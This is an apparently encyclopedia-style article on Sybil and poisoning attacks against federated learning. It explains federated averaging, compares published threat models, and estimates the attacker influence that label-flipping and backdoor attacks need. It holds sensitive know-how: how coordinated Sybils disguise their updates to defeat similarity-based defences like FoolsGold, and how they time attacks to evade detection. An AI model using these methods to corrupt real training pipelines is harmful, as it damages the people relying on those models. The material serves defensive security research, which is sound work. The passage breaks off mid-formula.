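# Sybil-Controlled Clients in Federated Learning: What the Poisoning Threat Model Assumes

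## What is a Sybil attack on federated learning?

Federated learning is a method of training one machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners. Many clients, such as phones or hospitals, each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the resulting change, called an update, to a central server. This server, the aggregator, combines the updates into a shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method and its name. In a Sybil attack, one adversary joins under several client identities, called Sybils, to gain more influence over the shared model than a single participant should have. Federated learning is vulnerable to this attack because the aggregator never sees the data, so it cannot check whether an update came from honest training. Unless somebody verifies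 identities, it also cannot tell whether two updates came from different parties.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The aggregator picks some of the clients, at random in the original scheme, and sends them the current parameters of the model. Each chosen client runs a number of steps of gradient descent on its own data, that is, it adjusts the parameters little by little so as to reduce the model's error there. It then returns its update, the difference between the parameters it ends with and the ones it received. The aggregator takes a weighted average of the updates and adds it to the model. Write $w_t$ for the model at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ for the set of clients taking part, $n_k$ for the number of training examples client $k$ holds and $\Delta_{k,t}$ for its update. Then

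$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_{k,t}, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k .$$

This is federated averaging. The weights $n_k/n$ give every training example the same say, whichever client holds it. If all clients take part and each takes a single step on all its data, the result is exactly the step that ordinary gradient descent would take on the pooled data. (The pseudocode of McMahan and colleagues sums over all clients, though only the chosen ones have trained. The weights add up to one only if $n$ counts the participants' examples alone.)

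For example, if three clients have 100, 300 and 600 examples, their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose one of the model's parameters is 2.00. The smallest client's update would raise it by 1.0, the middle one's would raise it by 0.5, and the largest one's would lower it by 0.2. The weighted average change is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.13, so the parameter becomes 2.13. A real model has many parameters (a small digit recogniser that McMahan and colleagues trained had 199,210), and the same rule updates each one.

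### Who the clients are and what they hold

The harm one malicious client can do depends on the size of the federation. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes cross-device federations of phones or household gadgets, such as the one behind Google's Gboard keyboard, from cross-silo federations of organisations, such as banks or hospitals. A cross-silo federation typically has between 2 and 100 clients, each known to the aggregator by name, and most of them take part in every round. A cross-device federation can draw on as many as $10^{10}$ devices. The aggregator selects some 50 to 5,000 of them for each round and cannot address a particular device, and a given device will probably take part only once in training a model, if at all. A malicious client can therefore do a great deal of harm as one of ten hospitals but may do almost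 none as one of millions of phones. The owner of such a phone can use Sybils to gain more influence.

The clients' data differ too. Statisticians call data independent and identically distributed, or IID, when every example is a fresh draw from one common distribution. If the clients' data were IID, each client would hold a miniature of the whole. In practice they are non-IID: a phone holds what its owner types, and a hospital holds the patients of its district. Avent and colleagues sort the differences into five kinds:

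- The inputs may differ, as handwriting does from one writer to the next.
- The mix of labels may differ (kangaroos appear in Australian photographs and hardly elsewhere).
- The same label may belong to different-looking inputs, as "house" does around the world.
- The same input may carry different labels, because people disagree about, say, the sentiment of a sentence.
- Some clients simply hold far more data than others.

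Names for these vary. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) uses "label distribution skew" for disagreement about the label of the same input, while Avent and colleagues use it for a different mix of labels.

Experimenters mostly study the uneven mix of labels because it is easy to produce from a standard dataset, usually MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. McMahan and colleagues sorted the MNIST training images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so most clients had examples of only two digits. Federated averaging still worked, but more slowly. In one configuration, the model needed 350 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 34 when the images were shuffled. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) gave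 each of ten clients images of only one digit.

An aggregator that has to accept such clients cannot treat a strange update as evidence of an attack. The honest client whose data contains only 1s will send updates unlike anyone else's. Where people honestly disagree about labels, a client with unusual opinions sends updates much like those of a client with falsified data.

### Poisoning

Poisoning a model means corrupting it during training. In untargeted poisoning, the adversary wants the model to perform badly on inputs in general. In targeted poisoning, the adversary wants errors on chosen inputs or classes and normal behaviour on everything else, partly to escape notice. For example, a fraud detector that misses one pattern of fraud may well still pass a test of its overall accuracy. The two categories can overlap. Avent and colleagues observe that an attack aimed at a feature that happens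 to occur in every test input is untargeted in effect, whatever the attacker intended.

Label flipping is the simplest targeted attack. The attacker changes the labels of training examples but not the inputs. In 2018 experiments by Fung and colleagues, malicious clients trained on images of the digit 1 labelled as 7, so that the shared model would learn to classify 1s as 7s. A backdoor attack instead trains the model to give a wrong answer when the input contains a trigger. In *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, a 2020 revision of the work, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh put a white pixel in the bottom-right corner of images of various digits and labelled them all 7. The backdoored model classifies ordinary digits correctly but classifies any digit with the pixel as a 7. The trigger can also be a rare natural feature. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier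 that an attacker has trained to label green cars as birds.

Label flipping and backdoors are easy to confuse, and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe the 1-to-7 experiment as a backdoor although its images carry no trigger. A successful label flip lowers accuracy on a whole class, so measuring accuracy class by class will reveal it, but a backdoor can stay hidden until an input contains the trigger.

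An adversary can use the clients they control for data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, the adversary corrupts only those clients' training data and lets them train by the rules. In model poisoning, the adversary can send any update, however it was computed. Model poisoning is more general because the adversary can also send the update that honest training on bad data would have produced. A defence that withstood every poisoned update would therefore also withstand poisoned data, but a defence that withstood poisoned data would not necessarily withstand model poisoning.

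### One adversary, many identities

The term "Sybil attack" is older than federated learning. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studied a problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers store files and run calculations for one another without central control. Such networks use redundancy to guard against bad participants. A computer gives the same job to several strangers so that it doesn't have to trust any one of them, but this doesn't help if the strangers are all the same party. Douceur distinguished an entity, the machine or party that acts, from an identity, the name or cryptographic key by which others know it. He asked whether a computer that sees only identities can find out how many entities are behind them.

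Without an authority to vouch for newcomers, a computer can test them itself by requiring work that one entity could not do twice at once, such as solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. But an adversary with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can solve ten puzzles and pass as ten participants. If the tests are not simultaneous, the adversary can pass any number of them, one after another, on the same machine. Alternatively, accepted members can vouch for new ones. A group of adversaries large enough to provide the required number of endorsements can then admit as many invented members as it likes. Even a single weak adversary can collect several identities if honest members test newcomers at different times.

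Douceur gave a short proof of each point. A network could close all the gaps only if its participants had nearly equal resources, everyone tested every identity at the same time, and each identity needed more participants to vouch for it than there were bad participants in the whole system. He judged these conditions unrealistic for any large network. He also showed that if a system can tolerate a fraction $\varphi$ of bad identities, and each bad entity can present $g$ identities, then the system can tolerate only a fraction $\varphi/g$ of bad entities. For example, a network designed to survive one bad participant in three can survive only one in thirty if each adversary can run ten identities.

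Federated learning's central server puts it outside Douceur's result only if the server, or someone it relies on, certifies that each identity belongs to a different party. An aggregator that accepts updates from every account that installs an app does not do this. A federation of hospitals can ask each member for a credential, because public authorities license hospitals, as Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*. Sybil attacks are therefore a problem for open federations, and for closed ones whose checks an adversary can get round.

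Averaging weights each client by the number of examples it reports, so an adversary can gain influence by adding identities. Suppose an adversary joins the three clients of the earlier example with two Sybils, each of which reports 500 examples and proposes to lower the parameter by 1.0. The honest clients propose the same updates as before, but the total is now 2,000 examples, so their weights fall by half and their joint contribution falls from 0.13 to 0.065. The Sybils hold the other half of the weight and contribute −0.5, so the parameter moves from 2.00 to about 1.57.

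A single client who falsely reported 1,000 examples would have had the same effect, and Fung and colleagues note that an adversary can easily inflate the count, for instance by copying the same data many times. Sybils are still useful because an aggregator can cap the weight of any one client, or count all clients equally, and neither measure stops an adversary who can register more clients. Sybils also improve the odds of selection. If the aggregator picks 1,000 devices a round from a population of a million, the owner of one device has a one in a thousand chance of taking part in each round. An adversary who adds 10,000 identities can expect about ten places in every round.

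In the federation with one digit per client, two Sybils training on mislabelled 1s alongside ten honest clients were enough to make the final model classify 96.2% of 1s as 7s.

Sybils can be fake clients, which are accounts with no real user or data behind them, or compromised clients, which are real participants that the adversary has taken over. Adversaries can use Sybils to poison the model, but Fung and colleagues also list attempts to infer what data other clients hold, to obtain the finished model without contributing to it, and to prolong the training.

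### What a threat model is for

Researchers can judge whether a federation is safe from such an attack only if they first specify the attacker. A threat model does this by stating what the adversary wants, knows and can do, and usually also which dangers it excludes. Avent and colleagues argue that researchers need such definitions to judge the worth of proposed defences, and they suggest specifying several properties, including whether the adversary can inspect the model and whether malicious clients can coordinate. Specifying the attacker makes a claim of security testable. Otherwise, the defender can dismiss any successful attack as one the defence was never meant to stop.

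Tertulino and colleagues, for example, tested a defence that accepts updates only from hospitals with a credential from a trusted issuer. Their threat model leaves out credentialed hospitals that cheat. The defence rejected every unauthorised submission, and the model performed as though there were no attack even when 60% of the identities were Sybils. When the researchers let credentialed hospitals flip their own labels, the defence did not stop them. The two findings are consistent, but a hospital needs to read the threat model to know which one applies.

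Fung and colleagues wrote their threat model as the basis for a defence of their own, FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of clients whose updates resemble one another too closely. Four assumptions carry it:

1. The aggregator is honest, and no adversary has compromised it.
2. The attacker acts only through the clients under their control and can neither see nor alter the data of the others.
3. A targeted attack succeeds only if the attacker exerts more influence on the target class than all honest clients together.
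4. Every class that the model is meant to recognise appears in the data of at least one honest client.

Some of these assumptions are conditions that a given federation either meets or does not: an honest aggregator, sealed-off data, and honest examples of every class. The requirement of majority influence is instead a prediction about the outcome of poisoned training, which an experiment can refute.

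## What can the attacker do, see and want?

Fung and colleagues first described their attacker in the 2018 paper. In 2020 they split the description into a general threat model, for Sybils with any aim, and a narrower one for the targeted poisoning that they built FoolsGold to stop. In both versions the attacker can create unlimited clients and send almost anything from each one, but sees little of what the honest clients do.

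### What the attacker can do

The attacker can join under any number of identities. In one 2020 experiment, Fung and colleagues let 990 Sybils join ten honest clients. A federation could check accounts with CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors) or cryptographic keys specific to each device. The 2020 version of their paper assumes that the federation has no such checks or that the attacker can get past them, either by registering malicious accounts or by taking over honest ones.

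This assumption covers two kinds of attacker. Someone who takes over a hospital's account also gains the hospital's records, while someone who invents a hospital has no patient data. The difference matters for label flipping, because an attacker who wants the model to read 1s as 7s needs images of 1s to mislabel. Anyone can download handwritten digits, but medical scans are harder to get.

A Sybil can send any update in any round. It need not train on data or follow the rules that honest clients apply on their own devices. For example, an aggregator may ask clients to protect their privacy by adding random noise to their updates, but Sybils can leave the noise out because the aggregator doesn't control the software on the attacker's machine. Sybils can also share what they know and plan their updates together. The 2018 threat model allows for several adversaries who do not collude, each with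 their own Sybils. The 2020 threat model omits this case, although Fung and colleagues tested it with five groups of five Sybils attacking different classes at once.

### What the attacker can see

The attacker can access training only through the interface that every client uses, which delivers the current model and accepts an update. They cannot see the honest clients' data or individual updates, or interfere with the aggregator. But they can compare successive versions of the model to work out what the honest clients did as a group.

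In the earlier example, two Sybils held half of the weight and moved a parameter from 2.00 to about 1.57. The attacker observes a change of −0.435. Their own clients contributed 0.5 × (−1.0) = −0.5, so the honest clients must together have contributed −0.435 + 0.5 = 0.065. In general, if $A$ is the set of Sybils taking part in a round and $H$ the set of honest clients,

$$\sum_{k \in H} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_{k,t} = (w_{t+1} - w_t) - \sum_{k \in A} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_{k,t}.$$

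The attacker knows everything on the right-hand side except perhaps $n$, the total number of examples. They can estimate their share of the weight by changing their own updates. Suppose the honest contribution stays about the same for two rounds, and the Sybils send −1.0 in the first and 0 in the second. If the parameter changes by −0.435 and then by 0.065, a difference of 1.0 in the Sybils' updates has made a difference of 0.5 in the result, so they hold half the weight.

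The attacker cannot work out each honest client's contribution from the honest total, because that gives one equation with three unknowns. The three honest clients proposed changes of 1.0, 0.5 and −0.2, with weights of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, but they would have produced the same total of 0.065 if each had proposed 0.13. The total reveals a client's contribution only when that client is the only honest one taking part.

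Even the total of the clients' updates is useful to an attacker. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues estimated the honest clients' updates to make their attack more effective (*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, 2018). Xie, Fang and Gong made a similar estimate from past models and their own malicious updates, and used it to decide how large the next malicious update should be (*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, 2024). Privacy attacks also use changes in the model, for instance to reconstruct examples that resemble a client's training data.

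In 2020 Fung and colleagues added that more Sybils bring more influence but no more information, because every Sybil receives the same snapshot of the model. This is true when all clients take part in every round, as in their experiments, but not when the aggregator sends the model only to a random selection of clients. If the aggregator picks 1,000 devices from a million each round, as in the earlier example, the owner of one device has about a one-in-a-million chance of receiving the model in two given rounds and seeing how it changed between them. An attacker who adds 10,000 identities will receive the model in all but about one in 20,000 rounds.

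The attacker also doesn't know how many honest clients there are or what data they hold, so it cannot calculate how many Sybils the attack needs. Neither version of the threat model specifies whether the attacker knows the aggregation rule. In their hardest tests, Fung and colleagues assume that the attacker knows it and that the Sybils can calculate the similarity scores FoolsGold would give them.

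### What the attacker wants

In the 2018 threat model, the attacker wants to make the model more likely to misclassify inputs of one class as another, without changing its output for inputs of any other class. Strictly meeting the second condition would be very hard because the classes share one model. Fung and colleagues later ask only that the other predictions change as little as possible.

In an experiment with two Sybils, accuracy fell from 96.5% to zero on 1s and from 90.2% to 88.8% on the other nine digits. If the ten digits are about equally common, overall accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points, which an operator would notice without looking at individual classes. If the target class made up only one input in a thousand, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by about 1.5 points, so the attack would be easier to hide.

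The general threat model of 2020 covers the other aims of Sybils as well, among them wasting the clients' bandwidth or processor time.

### What the threat model leaves out

Sybils can send any update, but both papers exclude attacks that multiply a malicious update until it outweighs the honest ones. Suppose ten clients have equal weight and one of them is malicious. That client can contribute −0.5 to the average change in a parameter by sending −5. If each malicious client could send only −1.0, the attacker would need nine of them alongside the nine honest clients to contribute the same −0.5. Scaling therefore lets an attacker use fewer clients, so the number of Sybils is a good measure of the attacker's strength only if scaling is impossible.

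Fung and colleagues justify the exclusion by pointing out that the aggregator can already detect updates of unusual size. In 2018 they cite Krum, which rejects updates that lie far from the others. But they argue in the same paper that Krum's variant Multi-Krum cannot protect a federation against Sybils, because it tolerates at most 33% malicious clients and an attacker can always register more. If the attacker has enough Sybils, their scaled updates may lie close to one another and the honest updates may look like the outliers. Norm bounding would be a better justification, because it shrinks every update that exceeds a fixed length, however many Sybils there are.

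The 2020 paper also requires synchronous training, in which the aggregator collects all the updates of a round and applies them together. In asynchronous training, the aggregator applies each update when it arrives, so it would have no complete round of updates to compare. The attacker might also see more, since anyone who fetched the model immediately before and after an honest client's update could recover that update by subtraction.

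On the defender's side, both versions also require that honest clients hold data for every class and that the aggregator see each update separately, which rules out secure aggregation.

Fung and colleagues dropped two other statements between the versions. In 2018 they assumed non-IID data, specifically that a model trained to fit any one client's data would perform poorly as a shared model. In 2020 they assumed only that the data are spread across clients and hidden, and they tested data ranging from one class per client to a uniform mixture. Only the 2018 threat model includes a requirement of majority influence. The 2020 paper instead reports that, in experiments, attacks on plain averaging became much more successful once the Sybils outnumbered the honest clients holding the target class.

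### How Sybils can behave

The 2020 paper classifies Sybil strategies by the data behind the updates, the degree of coordination and whether the Sybils stay in the federation.

Clones train on identical copies of one dataset, while act-alikes train on different datasets. Clowns send updates that the attacker generates without training. Even clones rarely send identical updates, because each training step uses a small random batch of examples. If two clones each draw 50 images at random from the same 6,000, their batches will have less than one image in common on average. If they used all their data at every step, their updates would be the same and the aggregator could easily detect the duplicates.

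The categories are not always clear in practice. Fung and colleagues describe the Sybils in their main experiments as clones, but in the backdoor experiment each Sybil held its own random subset of images with the white pixel, which makes these Sybils act-alikes by the paper's definition.

Uncoordinated Sybils do not communicate and rely on their number. A swarm shares information occasionally, and puppets synchronise in every round. *XFED* (2026) defines non-collusive attacks, a category similar to uncoordinated Sybils, in which compromised clients share no information with one another or with a command server while they generate their updates. These clients can still pursue the same goal, because the malware that infected them specifies it in advance. Uncoordinated Sybils can also share a goal that was set in advance.

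Coordination helps Sybils disguise themselves. Suppose two puppets both want to lower one parameter by 1, and the aggregator is looking for clients with similar updates. They choose a second parameter that has nothing to do with the attack. One of them raises it by 3 and the other lowers it by 3, so their updates are (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). The sum is (−2, 0), exactly as if they had left the second parameter alone. But the cosine similarity of the two updates, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones, has fallen from 1 to

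$$\frac{(-1)(-1) + (3)(-3)}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = -0.8 .$$

Fung and colleagues found that this trick defeated FoolsGold when the defense compared updates on all parameters, but failed when it compared only the parameters that matter most to the model's predictions.

Sybils can also time their attacks. In another test, they calculated how similar their past updates were and sent poisoned ones only when the similarity was low enough. Attacking less often reduces each Sybil's influence. If each can attack in only a quarter of the rounds, the attacker needs four Sybils to match the influence of one that attacks in every round.

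Finally, remainers join and stay, while churners leave and come back. A remainer can build a good reputation with the aggregator. A churner can return under a new name, so the aggregator cannot connect its past and present behaviour. This might be a problem for FoolsGold, which adds up each client's updates over many rounds. At the time, Fung and colleagues knew of no attack on federated learning that used churn.

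The three distinctions give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 strategies. Fung and colleagues claim protection mainly against one, uncoordinated clones that remain, and acknowledge that coordinated attacks can succeed.

### Two meanings of "limited"

Many papers call their attacker realistic or highly constrained. This can mean that the attacker controls only some clients, or that it can do only certain things with the clients it controls.

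Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, assume that malicious participants can change the training data on their own devices, but not other participants' data, the training algorithm or the aggregation. The attack therefore requires no expertise. A participant can relabel pictures of aeroplanes as birds without tampering with the software or knowing what kind of model the federation is training. The adversary can obtain malicious participants by adding devices, compromising existing ones or bribing their owners for some number of rounds.

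Fung and colleagues impose only the limit on which clients the attacker controls. Write $C$ for those clients. Both attackers can choose the update $\Delta_{k,t}$ only when $k$ belongs to $C$. For the attacker of Tolpegin and colleagues, the update must also satisfy

$$\Delta_{k,t} = \mathrm{Train}(w_t, D'_k)$$

for some dataset $D'_k$, where Train is the procedure that honest clients follow. The attacker of Fung and colleagues can send updates that no dataset would produce.

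A simple digit classifier shows how much this restriction matters. It scores each class by multiplying the brightness $x_j$ of every pixel, between 0 and 1, by a weight and adding up the results. When it trains on one image with the standard cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the weight linking pixel $j$ to class $c$ is $(p_c - y_c)\,x_j$, where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 if the image carries that label and 0 otherwise. This gradient always lies between −1 and 1, so with a learning rate of 0.1, one training step can change a weight by at most 0.1, whatever labels the attacker chooses. An attacker who writes the update directly can propose a change of 100. Excluding scaled updates removes most of this difference in size, but the attacker can still choose any direction, as the two puppets did.

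Later papers do not always distinguish the two limits. *PoiCGAN* (2026) cites Tolpegin and colleagues for its threat model but gives the attacker access to the compromised clients' optimisation procedures and model parameters as well as their data. If the attacker can change those procedures and parameters, the threat model differs from the one cited. *FLAegis* (2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, and for model poisoning it lets malicious clients see one another's updates but not those of honest clients.

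### Which results carry over

Attackers also differ in how much they know. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) assumes an attacker who runs fake clients, perhaps phones emulated on a single computer, and has no genuine data. This attacker knows only the models the aggregator sends out, not the aggregation rule, but can still do untargeted damage. They generate a random model $w'$, which will be about as accurate as guessing. In each round, every fake client sends $\lambda(w' - w_t)$, where $w_t$ is the current model and $\lambda$ is a large number, to push the current model towards the random one. If a parameter is 2.13 in the current model and 0.40 in the random one, and $\lambda$ is 10, each fake client proposes to change it by −17.3.

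At the other extreme, *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) assumes by default that the attacker knows the aggregation rule and every honest client's individual gradients. The attacker of Bhagoji and colleagues has genuine data but controls exactly one client. Tertulino and colleagues allow unlimited Sybils and arbitrary, coordinated updates, but they assume that the credential issuer is honest, so fake hospitals cannot pass the account check.

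| Threat model | Clients the attacker controls | Genuine data | Possible updates | Knowledge | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fung and colleagues | Any number, fake or compromised | Only on compromised clients | Any, except scaled-up ones | Shared model | Targeted |
| Tolpegin and colleagues | A percentage of all participants | Yes, with labels changed | Only the result of normal training | Own data | Targeted |
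| Bhagoji and colleagues | Exactly one | Yes, plus further examples from the same distribution | Any, including scaled-up ones | Shared model | Targeted |
| Cao and Gong | Many fake clients | None | Any, including scaled-up ones | Shared model | Untargeted |
| Khan and colleagues | 20% of clients by default | Yes | Any | Shared model, aggregation rule, honest clients' gradients | Untargeted |
| Tertulino and colleagues | Any number, but without credentials | In some attacks | Any | Shared model | Influence on the model |

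A result about one attacker applies to another only if their powers are related in the right way. Suppose attacker $B$ can do everything attacker $A$ can, in the same federation and with the same goal. Let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the strategies open to them, and $h(s)$ the harm that strategy $s$ does. Then $S_A \subseteq S_B$, so

$$\max_{s \in S_A} h(s) \le \max_{s \in S_B} h(s).$$

As with data poisoning and model poisoning, an attack that works for $A$ also works for $B$, and a defence that withstands everything $B$ can do also withstands $A$, but neither holds in reverse. Experiments provide stronger evidence about attacks than about defences, because one successful attack proves that the federation is vulnerable, while researchers can test a defence against only some of the possible strategies.

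The attacker that Fung and colleagues describe can therefore use the label-flipping attack of Tolpegin and colleagues, if it has suitable data and enough clients. Tolpegin and colleagues also propose a way to identify malicious participants by their updates, which they tested on participants who had flipped labels. Their results do not show that it would identify Sybils that send updates designed to look honest.

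Cao and Gong's attack needs no data, so an attacker with compromised clients could use it too. But it relies on scaling, which Fung and colleagues exclude. It is also untargeted, meaning it lowers the model's accuracy in general, so it provides little evidence about whether fake clients without data could make the model confuse two particular classes.

Khan and colleagues assume an attacker who can see the honest gradients. A defence that withstood every attacker of this kind would also withstand one with the same clients and goal who could not see them, but an attack that uses those gradients might fail without them. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) argues more broadly that much research relies on unrealistic threat models and so misrepresents how effective attacks would be in practice.

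The account checks that Tertulino and colleagues tested were successful, but that result does not apply to the attacker in Fung and colleagues' threat model. That attacker can get past such checks, perhaps by taking over a credentialed hospital.

The threat models of Bhagoji and colleagues and Fung and colleagues are the hardest to compare, because Bhagoji's attacker has a single client but may scale its updates, while Fung's has many clients but may not. Bhagoji and colleagues chose IID data because it makes a malicious update easier to distinguish from honest ones, yet one client out of ten still made the model misclassify the chosen input. This shows that the majority-influence requirement fails for attackers who can scale their updates, but does not refute it for Sybils that send updates of ordinary size.

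## How much influence does a poisoning attack need?

In 2018 Fung and colleagues wrote that an attacker facing many honest clients needs "more influence on their target class than the total honest influence on this class". The target class is the one the attacker wants the model to misclassify, which in the 1-to-7 attack is the 1s. Tolpegin and colleagues call this the source class and use "target" for the false label. The attacker therefore has to outweigh only the honest clients that train on 1s, and even a large federation may have few of those.

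Under federated averaging, a client's influence on a class depends on its weight and on how much of its data belongs to that class. Suppose client $k$ reports $n_k$ examples and a fraction $q_k$ of them are images of the target class. If $A$ is the set of Sybils and $H$ the set of honest clients, a label-flipping attack meets the majority-influence requirement when

$$\sum_{k \in A} n_k q_k > \sum_{k \in H} n_k q_k .$$

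If every client reports its true number of examples, $n_k q_k$ is the number of images of the class in client $k$'s training data. The mislabelled 1s in the federation must then outnumber the correctly labelled 1s. Fung and colleagues gave all clients equal weight in their experiments, so they could count clients instead of writing the requirement as a formula.

### Two Sybils against one honest client

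Their first evidence was the MNIST experiment, in which ten honest clients each held images of one digit. The model was a softmax classifier, like the simple digit classifier described earlier. In each of 3,000 rounds, every client computed an update from 50 random images of its own. The Sybils did the same with their mislabelled 1s.

| Sybils | 1s classified correctly | 1s classified as 7s | Accuracy on the other nine digits |
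|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 60.7% | 35.9% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 96.2% | 88.8% |

Two Sybils made up only 17% of the twelve clients, but they outweighed the one honest client that had any 1s by two to one. The other nine honest clients had no 1s with which to correct the model. In all three runs, the model classified about 96% of the 1s as either 1s or 7s, so the Sybils made it mislabel as 7s nearly all the 1s it could otherwise have recognised.

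Fung and colleagues repeated the attack with up to nine Sybils, and the success rate rose sharply once there was more than one. This fits the requirement but tests it only weakly, because every digit had exactly one honest holder. The attacker might have needed to outnumber the honest holders, or might have needed only two Sybils regardless of the number of honest holders. An experiment with four Sybils against five honest holders of the same digit would have distinguished these possibilities.

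### Where the threshold comes from

Fung and colleagues give no derivation of the requirement, but a simplified model shows why a majority should matter. Suppose that honest clients and Sybils train on the same images of 1s, which the honest clients label 1 and the Sybils label 7. Let $I_H$ be the class influence of the honest clients and $I_A$ that of the Sybils, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the label 7. The remaining probability, $1-p$, goes to the label 1. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label in the data, so the combined loss is

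$$L(p) = -I_H \log(1-p) - I_A \log p .$$

Its derivative is $I_H/(1-p) - I_A/p$, which is zero when

$$p = \frac{I_A}{I_A + I_H}.$$

The model outputs the more probable label, so it classifies the image as a 7 only if $p$ is greater than one half, which means $I_A > I_H$. A smaller group of Sybils changes the probabilities but not the output. For example, if the honest clients have nine times the Sybils' influence, the model gives the false label a probability of 0.1 and still classifies the image as a 1.

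Gradient descent reaches this balance because a client's update pushes harder the further the model's prediction is from the client's label. The Sybils' updates push the score for 7 up with a force of $I_A(1-p)$, and the honest clients' updates push it down with a force of $I_H\,p$. Suppose $I_A$ is 1, $I_H$ is 9 and the model starts with $p = 0.01$. The upward force is 0.99 and the downward force is only 0.09, because the model's prediction is already close to the honest labels. The probability of the false label, $p$, rises until it reaches 0.1, where both forces are 0.9.

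With one Sybil against one honest client, the formula gives $p = 0.5$, an exact tie. With two Sybils, it gives $p = 2/3$, so the model should misclassify every 1. The measured success rates were 35.9% with one Sybil and 96.2% with two, close to what one would expect from a tie and a clear majority.

The formula assumes that the model can learn each image's label separately. A real classifier uses the same parameters for all images, so some 1s will flip before others, perhaps because they are slanted and look more like 7s. The formula also leaves out the honest images of 7s and the other digits, the randomness of small batches, and the possibility that training stops before the two sides reach a balance.

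### Share of the class and share of the clients

Experiments with unevenly spread data can separate an attacker's share of the clients from its share of the targeted class's examples. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) first trained an image classifier centrally on ten kinds of drawing from Quick, Draw!, a collection of sketches from an online game. Ten clients with very different numbers of circles then continued to train its final layer for 50 rounds. The malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts.

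| Malicious clients | Share of aggregation weight | Share of circles relabelled | Circles classified as donuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% |
| 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

Five malicious clients with half the total weight had no effect, because they held only about a fifth of the circles. Three clients with a third of the weight did some damage, because they held most of the circles. Perifanis and Pavlidis explain that averaging approximately minimises the loss on all clients' pooled data, so the model predicts the false label only if most labels in the pool are false. This is much the same reasoning as in the simplified model.

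Under the simplified model, a 64.3% share should also have flipped every circle, but only 12.6% flipped. One reason may be that the classifier could already recognise circles when the attack began, and the success rate was still rising slowly when training stopped. The test also favoured the defender, because 403 of its 500 circles came from the clean data used in the central training, while the clients trained on unusually hard drawings. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each setting only once, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, the three-client attack was more successful than the five-client one, the opposite of what the number of clients or their total weight would predict.

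Backdoors follow a different pattern because no honest client holds images with the trigger. In the same experiments, a backdoor reached a 21.9% success rate when only 6.8% of the training images contained the trigger.

### Damage below a majority

Experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues are evidence against a sharp threshold. They spread the training images evenly over 50 clients. Each malicious client had the same mix of classes as the others and relabelled one class, so the attacker controlled the same share of that class as of the clients. In one experiment, on the CIFAR-10 collection of photographs, the malicious clients relabelled dogs as cats. Without an attack, the model recognised about 69% of the dogs. This fell by 8 percentage points when 10% of the clients were malicious, by 25 points at 20% and by 50 points at 30%. At 40%, the model recognised no dogs.

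Some of this early damage is expected when classes overlap. Suppose 60% of the images with a certain blurry appearance are dogs and 40% are cats. If a fraction $f$ of all clients relabel their dogs as cats, the share of these images labelled "dog" falls to $0.6(1-f)$ and the share labelled "cat" rises to $0.4 + 0.6f$. "Cat" becomes the more common label once $f$ exceeds one sixth. For images of which 90% are dogs, $f$ must exceed 44%. The most ambiguous images therefore flip first, and the damage grows gradually as the attacker gains clients.

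Ambiguity between classes can't fully explain how much harm an attack does, though. Before the attack, the model mistook 200 dogs in the test set for cats but only 16 aeroplanes for birds, yet the attack on aeroplanes did more harm in most settings. In Fashion-MNIST, a collection of pictures of clothing, the model seldom confused trousers with dresses. Relabelling trousers lowered accuracy on that class by only 2 points with 20% malicious clients but by 40 points with 30%, which looks like a threshold well below one half.

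The majority requirement is therefore too strict if flipping part of a class counts as a successful attack. It is a better guide, though still a rough one, to when an attacker using updates of ordinary size can take over a class that the model recognises well. Other attackers may not need a majority, for instance because they can scale their updates.

### Counting the Sybils

An attacker can have most of the influence on one class while controlling a small minority of clients, even if every honest client holds some of that class. Suppose 1,000 honest clients have equal weight and each holds the same mix of ten equally common classes. A tenth of each client's data is in the target class, so together they have as much influence on it as 100 clients that hold only that class. If every Sybil holds only the target class, the attacker needs 101 Sybils for a majority, or 9.2% of the 1,101 clients.

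Rarer classes need fewer Sybils. If the class makes up 2% of the data, the honest clients have the influence of 20 dedicated clients, and 21 Sybils, about 2.1% of the federation, outweigh them. In general, if the class makes up a fraction $q$ of the honest data and all clients have equal weight, the attacker needs more than a fraction

$$\frac{q}{1+q}$$

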